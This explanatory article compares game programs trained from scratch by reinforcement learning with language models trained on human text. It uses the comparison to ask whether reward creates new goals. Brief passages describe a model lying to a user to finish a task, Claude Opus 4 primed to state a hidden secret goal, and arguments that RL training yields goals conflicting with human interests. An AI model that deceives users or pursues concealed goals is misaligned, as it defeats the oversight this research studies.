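# Game-playing systems trained from scratch, compared with reinforcement learning on pretrained models

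## Reward, human data and the question the game systems are used to answer

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind published between 2017 and 2020. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. None of them trained on human games. All three reached superhuman strength at Go, and AlphaZero and MuZero also did so at chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

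Unlike game systems trained from scratch, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start with pretraining, in which developers train them to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text. Reinforcement learning comes later, as part of post-training.

People who study the risks of AI disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model. Some hold that a scalar reward, a single number that scores an action or a whole episode, can give the model goals it did not have before. Others hold that reward mostly changes how often the model shows dispositions it picked up from human text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take the second view and infer that dangerous behaviour in language models should look familiar, arising from traits such as ambition or resentment. Auditors could then search for it with concepts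 they already have, but that search may miss any new goals that reward creates.

The dispute is hard to settle with language models alone because all of them learn from both human text and rewards. If a model lies to a user in order to finish a task, it may have learned to lie from text in which people lie or from rewards for finished tasks, and the lie looks the same either way. Game systems trained from scratch don't learn from human text, which removes one of the two possible causes. Marks and colleagues cite them as proof that goal-directed behaviour can arise from reward alone, and call the result "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like" (the shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, is a common image for a mind with nothing human in it). Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects future AI to be more like MuZero than like today's language models, at least where safety is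 concerned.

A Go program such as AlphaZero differs from a chatbot in more than its lack of human data. It also plays on a fixed board, gets a reward that always matches who won, and looks ahead through possible moves and replies before it chooses (a tree search). Any of these could explain other differences between the two systems. Training the same system twice, once with human data and once without, would give better evidence about the effect of human data.

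### Learning noughts and crosses from wins and losses

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole procedure. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a teaching page, describes a learner that keeps a table with one number for each board position: its estimate of the chance of winning from there. A won position counts 1, a lost one 0 and a draw 0.5. Every position whose worth the learner does not yet know starts at 0.5. On its turn the learner usually moves to the position with the highest number, but about one move in ten is random, so that it keeps visiting positions it would otherwise ignore. After each move it shifts the number of the position it has left, V(s), part of the way towards the number of the position it has reached, V(s′):

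new V(s) = V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose α is 0.5 and a learner passes through position A, then position B, and then wins. The first time, A stays at 0.5, because B is also at 0.5 when the learner gets there, and B rises to 0.75. The second time the learner follows this route, A rises to 0.625 and B to 0.875. With more games, the effect of the win spreads back to earlier positions, and after several thousand games the numbers stop changing much.

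This example introduces most of the field's vocabulary. The reward is the result at the end of the game, and it is the only instruction the learner gets. Nobody tells it that the centre is useful or that two open lines beat one. The numbers in the table are its value estimates. Its policy is its rule for choosing moves, which in general gives each possible action a probability. If the opponent is a copy of the learner that improves along with it, the training is called self-play. Because the table starts with no human examples, this is called training from scratch, or tabula rasa.

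Go has far too many positions to list in a table, so AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network instead (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The network takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, so it serves as both policy network and value network. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, start at random values. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

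### Copying people first

A second player starts with a record of human games. In an invented example, people open in the centre in 60 games out of 100, in a corner in 30 and on an edge in 10. A player that copies them will open with the same frequencies, whether or not those openings are good. So far, it has learned without any reward. The tendencies it picks up by copying are a human prior, which need not produce skilful play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that copying networks tend to be weaker than the people they copy in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy.

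Pretraining is this copying step applied to text. A language model has to predict the words of novelists, forum users, programmers and characters in stories, so it learns to imitate many different people, whereas the noughts-and-crosses copier learns a single average habit.

Reward can enter after the copying in two ways, and the difference between them matters for nearly everything that follows.

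With initialisation, the human record sets only the starting point. Training begins with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and if corner openings win more often, their share rises and can go as far as 100%. The human record still influences the result, because a player learns only from moves it tries, and it will hardly ever try an opening that starts at one chance in a million.

With anchoring, the human policy stays in force throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues have each player maximise

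expected reward − λ × KL(own policy ‖ human policy)

where the KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the price of differing. For a single choice like the opening move, the best policy under this rule multiplies each human probability by exp(average result / λ) and rescales so that the total is 1. Say corner openings score 0.9 on average, the centre 0.8 and edges 0.7. With λ = 1 the anchored player opens in a corner 32% of the time, barely above the human 30%. With λ = 0.1 it does so 56% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 more than 99.9%. So a weak enough anchor hardly holds at all. On the other hand, a move with a human probability of exactly zero stays at zero for any λ above zero, however well it would have scored.

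Reinforcement learning on a language model always involves initialisation, since it starts from the pretrained weights, but it only sometimes involves anchoring. Byrnes mentions that developers occasionally use a KL penalty when training on human preferences, to keep the weights from drifting far from pretraining.

### What "alien" can mean

Writers on both sides describe AI systems as alien, or deny that they are, and the word covers at least three claims.

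One question is whether a system's strategy is unfamiliar, meaning that it achieves its goal in a way that people do not use or would not expect. The evidence comes from looking at the system's moves. The usual example is move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, though that version had started from human games. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may play in a way "qualitatively different" from humans, because a network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

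A system has an unfamiliar internal concept if its network tracks a distinction that people have no name for. Researchers have to look inside the network to find such concepts, because moves are a poor guide to them. A baffling move may come from ordinary ideas and deeper calculation. A system may also rely on something odd even when its behaviour looks ordinary. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives the example of image classifiers, which sort pictures well enough for practical use but fail on specially altered images that would fool no human.

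The third claim is about goals. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes an AI's aims as states of the world that it calculates and plans towards, as a chess program "aims" for checkmate. A chess program can have the same goal as every beginner and still reach it by a strategy no grandmaster would have found.

It is harder to show that a system has a goal than that it has a strategy, because a goal has to persist when circumstances change. A disposition is weaker than a goal, since it is only a tendency to behave in some way. The self-taught noughts-and-crosses player certainly has a disposition to complete lines of three. But every game it has played rewarded completed lines, so we can't tell from its past games whether it pursues wins, pursues lines for their own sake, or completes lines out of habit. To find out, somebody would have to change the rules so that three in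 a row loses. The simple table-based learner, with the old values in its table frozen, would keep completing lines and losing, which suggests habit.

Evidence for one of these claims therefore counts as evidence for another only if an argument links them. Carlsmith, for example, argues that pretraining gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. He grants that a system can understand honesty perfectly well without being motivated by it. He also warns against calling a system alien merely because its behaviour comes from a messy combination of separate mechanisms, since human behaviour does too.

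Whether a goal is alien is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about keeping its secret goal hidden, and the model completed the line by giving the goal as making paperclips. That is a bad goal for an AI to have, but it is also the stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and they think the model probably drew it from its pretraining text.

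### The camps and the three questions

Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model learned to simulate. Byrnes thinks language models behave decently because they imitate people, and that reinforcement learning by default produces ruthless pursuit of goals. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* similarly argues that such training "is about solving problems, not mimicking humans". In a comment on *The persona selection model*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects heavy training to distort the original character gradually until it matches nobody in the training text. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect anything like current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith, who reviews their book, thinks systems with somewhat strange motives could still follow instructions safely. In *The Alignment Problem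 from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that fine-tuned pretrained models could end up with goals that conflict with human interests. Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes the optimistic view that designers will be able to steer reward-trained agents reliably.

People who expect new goals disagree about which ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists reward itself, a mixture of context-specific habits, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Its publisher, Redwood Research, takes the middle position that the outcome depends on both what reward favours and how likely each pattern was to begin with.

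Three questions run through all of this.

1. What does reward produce when there is no human prior?
2. How much does a human prior change the result?
3. Could enough reinforcement learning undo that change?

The game systems are most relevant to the first question, but even there the kind of game matters. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a balanced game, a player using an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. There is no such guarantee when players need to cooperate, because many conventions can work and people use only a few. Programs that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. The answer to the second question may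 well differ, then, between Go and tasks that involve working with people.

On the third, Byrnes offers some admittedly made-up figures. A network with random weights might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and the same model after all its reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Pretraining would then account for a factor of 10⁴⁷ and reinforcement learning for a factor of 300. With these numbers, reweighting is a fair description of what reinforcement learning does. But a factor of 300 is enough to turn a tendency that appears in 0.1% of cases into one that appears in 30% of them, and Byrnes adds that the description may stop being accurate if reinforcement learning grows. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short forum post from 2026, suggests that light training may select among human-like characters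 and heavy training may move the model away from them, and asks where that change happens and how it could be measured.

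## How AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero were trained

The first AlphaGo learned from human games, used features that people had designed for Go, and relied on a simulator that applied the rules. DeepMind's researchers developed MuZero largely by removing each of these in turn over about four years, and the resulting programs still reached superhuman strength.

All four systems use tree search. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no program can examine every line of play. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, examines a sample instead. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), it worked much better in Go than older methods that tried all moves, but for years the best programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs.

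### From human games to random weights

AlphaGo combined neural networks with search. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that this training used 30 million positions. DeepMind then refined the network by reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself. In a match, the search used the policy network to choose which moves to consider. It used both the value network and rollouts to evaluate the positions it reached. Rollouts are quick games in which a simpler policy plays on to the end.

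This version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played. Silver and colleagues repeated that procedure several times and describe it as a first step towards training from scratch.

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It already had the network design, learning algorithm and search of AlphaGo Zero, but it kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and handcrafted features (inputs people designed to describe a Go position). It also used human games for initialisation.

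AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the handcrafted features and the rollouts. Its only inputs were the positions of the stones over the last few turns and the colour to move. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

That score is a poor measure of the effect of human data, because Silver and colleagues had also changed the network. To measure the effect of the new design, they trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, which has shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable, added over 600 Elo points. (A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75% of the time.) Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Comparisons with Master, and with a copy of the new network trained on human moves, better isolate the effect of human data.

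### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own games

Training repeats a loop in which the program plays itself, stores the games and adjusts the network to fit them. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √(total visits at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

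where N is the number of times the search has already tried the move from position s, Q is the average value of the positions it reached that way, P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks with every visit, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the network's first guess.

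When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages Q along the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual score.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, written π. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves in proportion to their visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that any legal move might be tried.

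At the end of the game the program labels each stored position with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position now has two training targets, π and z. The network's own outputs for the position are its move probabilities p and its forecast of the result, v. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

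l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. To calculate the second, the program multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This term is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third term is the sum of the squared weights, ‖θ‖², multiplied by a constant, c, of 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which limits overfitting.

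In an invented position with three legal moves, the search visits the moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times, so π is 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The network had assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and had predicted v = 0.2 in a game that the player went on to win. The value term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is about 0.85 with natural logarithms, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. Training on this position raises both v and the probability of the first move.

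The loop works because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose without it. Once the network has learned to propose those moves itself, the next search starts from better guesses and can find stronger moves with the same 1,600 simulations. Silver and colleagues saved a new version of the network after every 1,000 batches and had it play 400 games against the best version so far. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it replaced the best version and was used to generate the self-play games.

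AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games and trained the network on 700,000 batches, about 1.4 billion positions counting repeats. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days. It produced 29 million games and used 3.1 million batches of the same size. The resulting program reached 5,185 Elo with search. Without search, the same network reached 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's 3,144.

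### AlphaZero and the parts specific to Go

A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection. AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry by training on all eight versions of every position and by randomly rotating or reflecting the board during search. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), therefore used neither technique in any game, including Go. It also dropped the 400-game test between versions and used the same search settings for every game, except that the noise was scaled to the usual number of legal moves. Since chess and shogi allow draws, AlphaZero's value output estimates the expected result, with a draw counting as 0.

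AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, and ran 800 simulations to choose each move during training. Chess took 44 million games and nine hours, shogi 24 million games and 12 hours, and Go 21 million games and 34 hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips generated the games. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish and eight of 100 against the shogi champion Elmo. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

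### MuZero and the learned model

AlphaZero's search uses a simulator with the rules built in to compute the board position after each move it considers. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a model that the program learns.

MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function converts recent board positions, or screen images from a video game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. The search works as before, but it uses hidden states instead of constructing future boards.

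MuZero trains on stretches of games it has played. It converts the first position of a stretch into a hidden state, then applies the dynamics function to the next five moves played. At each step it compares the predicted move probabilities with those the search recommended, the predicted value with the result, and the predicted reward with the reward it received. The hidden state only has to contain what helps with these three predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

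According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the search it relies on the network, which soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in the games it is trained on. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

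MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, it set new records for mean and median score. Its Go model remained effective in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped little beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

MuZero wasn't given the rules, but a real game environment still enforced them during training. The environment showed which moves were legal at each turn, what the board looked like after each move and who had won. MuZero had to learn from these observations what AlphaZero could get directly from the rules while it searched.

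| Program | Human games | Handcrafted Go features | Board symmetries | Rules inside the search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | For starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | Legal moves at the current position only | Yes |

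### How much information the reward carries

The result of a Go game with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so their results carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. For the 40-day run, the limit is 3.6 megabytes. These are upper limits because a result carries less information when one side is the favourite. If the favourite wins 90% of the time, the result carries about 0.47 bits on average.

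The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has roughly 22 million weights, calculated from the layers described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026), which reuses the design. The game results from the three-day run amount to less than a quarter of a bit per weight.

The network reached superhuman Go by learning from the search's move probabilities as well as from the 0.6 megabytes of reward, because the loss includes both as targets. At every position, the search supplies probabilities for up to 362 moves (361 points on the board, plus passing). Even if the network learned only which move the search rated highest, identifying one move out of 362 takes about 8.5 bits. Assuming 200 moves a game, that comes to about 1,700 bits per game, compared with one bit from the result.

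Most of that information would be redundant for a network that already predicts the search well. A fairer count includes only the correction, which is the KL divergence between the search probabilities and the network's. In the invented position above, it is about 0.2 bits. At that rate, a 200-move game would supply about 40 bits, still far more than the game's result does.

The program computes this extra signal without human input, using the rules, which determine the positions that can follow and who has won, and the network's own evaluations of those positions. At the start of training the weights are random and the evaluations are worthless, so the first useful information must come from finished games. Once the network can evaluate positions near the end, the search can use those evaluations a few moves earlier, and the network gradually learns to evaluate earlier positions too. *Revisiting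 Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in a toy game with seven states, where a method that uses no search learned the right moves near the finish before those near the start.

Even the one bit of reward at the end of a game comes from the rules, because the program uses them to determine the winner from the final board. A fast enough computer could in principle derive perfect play from the rules alone. The count of bits therefore measures how little the scalar reward contributes directly, not how much the network has learned about Go. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but unlike a learner with only a score, it had an exact simulator and a search that used computing time to produce a detailed training target for every move.

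### Learning Go without search

Whether a program can learn Go well without looking ahead was an open question for years. In model-free learning, a program learns from the moves it has made and does not search through imagined ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Ms. Pacman by removing MuZero's search and training the network with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates a value for each possible action. This version learned more slowly than the full MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

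Liu and Wang's program QZero uses Q-learning on the full 19×19 Go board. Its single network starts from random weights and estimates the value of every move. After a move in self-play, the program shifts its estimate for that move towards the value of the position that followed, with the sign reversed because the opponent plays next. This update is similar to the noughts-and-crosses rule, but uses a network instead of a table. A bonus for varied play keeps the program exploring. QZero uses no human games and does no search in training or play.

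Liu and Wang's first three attempts failed. The network was learning from its own random estimates, and its outputs collapsed to identical values. They then added an initial training stage that used the results of finished games as targets, and the network began to learn in all three of the next attempts. Their reward depends on the winning margin, so it contains more than one bit. A half-point win is worth about 5.4, and a win by 20.5 points is worth about 7.7.

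Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics processors and report that it reached a level "comparable to that of AlphaGo". They are comparing it with AlphaGo's network without search, which they put at about 2,200 Elo. QZero settled at amateur 5 dan on an online platform, which they estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. Top professionals are at about 3,600 to 3,800, so QZero is far from superhuman play. It was still improving when they tested it, so the method may not have reached its limit.

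Ota and colleagues' program, KLENT, also starts from random weights and trains without search. It learns move probabilities π and action values Q, and computes its improved policy π′ from them directly:

π′(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β)]

α sets the reward for variety, and β sets the penalty for KL divergence from the current policy. The formula resembles the anchoring rule from the Diplomacy work, but its reference policy is the program's own latest policy, which changes with every update. The penalty therefore slows change without keeping the program near human play. Ota and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that AlphaZero's search also approximately solves a problem of this form, which helps explain why a formula can replace the search.

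Across five smaller board games, including Go on a 9×9 board, KLENT needed 75 million simulated positions to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed to need fewer simulations, needed 300 million. When Ota and colleagues then let all the programs search during test matches, KLENT won 89% of its 9×9 Go games against the fixed opponent, while Gumbel AlphaZero won 37% and AlphaZero won 7% after the same amount of training. On the full 19×19 board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. Ota and colleagues used networks trained by other groups as opponents and in a preliminary check of one setting, but KLENT did not start from those networks' weights.

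A program can learn Go without human games or search during training, but neither study reports superhuman play on the full board without search. Ota and colleagues claim only that their method is efficient, and they say AlphaZero's approach may still be stronger when computing power is plentiful.

### Whether the systems were blank slates

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting tabula rasa and put "without human knowledge" in their paper's title. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes both descriptions in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats cognition as the product of experience and of built-in algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge, so a true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

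Programmers built several things into AlphaGo Zero before training. They wrote its tree search and gave it the rules, the size of the board and the board's symmetries. Its convolutional layers apply the same pattern detectors all over the board, which builds in the assumption that a shape means much the same wherever it appears. Marcus adds that the designers knew Go and computer Go very well, since Fan Hui was a co-author and ten of the team had worked on the first AlphaGo.

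Silver and colleagues had disclosed much of this themselves. Their list of the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero has four items:

1. The complete rules, which the search uses to simulate moves, identify legal ones and score finished games.
2. A scoring method (Tromp-Taylor) that still works if a game stops before the players have settled their borders.
3. A network whose input has the shape of the 19×19 board.
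4. The symmetries of the board and the interchangeability of the two colours.

Silver and colleagues left out a rule, used in all earlier programs, that forbids a player to fill in its own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive). But their list of the knowledge given to the program does not count the tree search, which Marcus thinks matters most. The search settings were also not neutral, because Silver and colleagues had tuned them using a network from a preliminary run.

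The symmetries proved unnecessary in Go, since AlphaZero did not use them and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Marcus noted that DeepMind also left them out for chess, where they would have been harmful, and he took this as an example of human judgement entering the system.

Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to structure its designers had built in. He suspected that DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had neither rules nor tree search, would fail at Go, but he had no experiment to cite. QZero, which uses a related method, now provides an approximate test. Its 5-dan rank counts against the idea that a program must search to play Go well, but it is still weaker than professionals, which is compatible with Marcus's claim about the highest level of play. The test is imperfect because QZero had little computing power and kept the convolutional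 layers, the symmetries and a filter for illegal moves.

MuZero answers the part of the objection about the rules. Marcus had expected a system that could play both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than either program had alone. MuZero played both with one algorithm and was given less information about the rules than AlphaZero, although on Atari it used a tree search, which the earlier Atari program had lacked.

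MuZero does little to answer the rest of the objection. It still uses search, convolutional layers and grid-shaped input, as well as some knowledge of particular games. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the last 100 positions, compared with eight in Go and shogi, so that it could predict draws correctly. They also trained it from scratch for each game, whereas Marcus points out that a person can switch to a board of another size or play to lose without relearning the game.

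The built-in items concern the board and the method of looking ahead, and none of them records how people play or favors the moves humans choose. Marcus is therefore right that the slate was not blank, but AlphaGo Zero and its successors still lacked a prior toward human play, which is the kind of prior that matters for the comparison with language models. His objection has more force against the idea that these systems show what reward alone can do in any setting. He thinks the same machinery may well be enough for other two-player games with no hidden information or chance, but expects it to work less well the less a task resembles such games.

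## How far their play and their internal concepts differ from ours

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not learn from human games, so any resemblance between their play and ours must come from the game itself, not from imitation. Both systems resemble us a good deal in the basics and less in the details. The most famous example of strange machine play, though, comes from the first AlphaGo.

### Move 37

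In the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black. With move 37 it played a shoulder hit, placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to Lee's stone on the fourth. A shoulder hit pushes the opponent along the edge, giving them territory there and the attacker influence over the centre. Professionals often played shoulder hits on the fourth line. Playing one on the fifth gives the opponent an extra row of territory, and conventional teaching held that influence in the centre did not make up for it.

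When AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, called AlphaGo's move "not a human move". AlphaGo won the game.

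David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later found that the policy network had given the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search could override the policy network, using the search rule from the previous section. Suppose, for example, that k is 5 and the policy's favourite move has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.1. A rival move has a probability of 0.0001, and the search counts its value as 0 until it tries it. The rival's bonus is negligible at first, but it grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, while the favourite's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move more often. After about 50,000 simulations, the search tries the rival for the first time. If the positions it leads to look better than 0.1, the search keeps returning to it. If the human policy had given the move a probability of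 exactly zero, the bonus would have stayed at zero however long the search ran.

AlphaGo's policy network began by imitating human experts, so Move 37 doesn't show what training from scratch produces. It is evidence that reward and search can move a system away from the human play it first learned.

Later programs make move 37 look less remarkable. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, rates it as a very good move but not the only one. Its assessment of the game barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves, and it rates Lee Sedol's reply as the best available. Before any search, KataGo's network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the estimated probability that a human would play it. The move's value depends on whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later, not on a long tactical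 sequence, and professionals in 2016 judged the usefulness of those shapes differently.

### What self-play rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero is a better test of training from scratch. Silver and colleagues tracked its joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over centuries. Five well-known human joseki appeared in its self-play games. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. After 47 hours, the most frequent was a corner invasion also common among professionals. Later, it mostly played a variation of that invasion that professionals had not known.

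Its games also went through stages that a Go teacher would recognise. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. After 70 hours, it fought several battles at once in a game that White won by half a point.

Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase works. A likely reason for the difference is that people can follow the diagonal with a finger, while the network has to pass information about a distant stone through many layers, each of which combines only neighbouring points. Its search also has to follow one line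 for dozens of moves.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tracked the network's opening moves over a million training steps and compared them with human games going back to 1475. AlphaZero's choices stayed close to random for about the first 25,000 steps. Between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it learned standard openings. It came to favour advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares on the first move, and the combined probability it gave to the four usual replies to the king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%.

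AlphaZero's range of first moves in chess narrowed during training, while the range human players used widened over the centuries. This range can be measured in bits, with 20 equally likely first moves giving log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three training runs. In recorded games from before 1800, human players almost always opened with the king's pawn, which gives 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure had risen to 1.87. Part of the remaining gap comes from randomness deliberately added to AlphaZero's training games, which keeps some probability on every first move.

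McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. Two runs settled on the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two on the more traditional pawn move 3...a6, with 89% and 86%. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, made it fashionable. Theorists now see little difference between the two moves. When several moves are about equally good, chance events in training determine which one the system prefers, because the reward is about the same for each. Some of the difference between AlphaZero and human players is of this kind, since two runs of AlphaZero can differ just as much.

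### Moves that look slack

Commentators often noticed that AlphaGo made moves that seemed to give points away when it was ahead. It made them because its reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50, so it maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin.

If one move has a 99% chance of winning by half a point and another has a 95% chance of winning by 20.5 points, their expected rewards are 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The program therefore plays the first, which looks like a waste of 20 points to an observer who counts them. The same reward also produces wild moves in lost positions. If sensible play is certain to lose by a few points, a trick that works one time in 50 has a higher expected reward, even if it usually turns a narrow defeat into a heavy one.

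A different reward would change this behaviour. QZero's reward grows with the winning margin, so it would get about 5.4 and 7.7 for these two wins. If its reward for a loss is −5.4, its expected reward is about 5.3 for the safe move and 7.0 for the ambitious one, so it should prefer the latter. QZero and AlphaGo Zero both trained from scratch but had different rewards, while AlphaGo learned from human games and had the same reward as AlphaGo Zero. We can therefore learn about the scoring rule from slack-looking moves, but very little about the absence of human data.

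Chess has no winning margin, but a similar effect appears in how long AlphaZero takes to win. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards a quick win. Human players who are ahead usually simplify the position to finish the game with less effort and risk, whereas AlphaZero sometimes takes a slow strategic route. AlphaZero also learned against an opponent exactly as good as itself, so its training was less likely to teach it to choose a confusing line in a drawn position in the hope of a mistake, as a human might.

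### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Similar moves could still come from quite different internal concepts. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts inside the network. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a concept, such as how safe the king is, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given position. If a simple formula is accurate, the activations must contain that information in an accessible form.

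They took most of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For numerical concepts they fitted each probe to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. Each of the network's 20 layers outputs 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the size of the probe's weights pushed it to use only a few of them. They scored the result by

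r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ the probe's estimate and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers in place of a concept.

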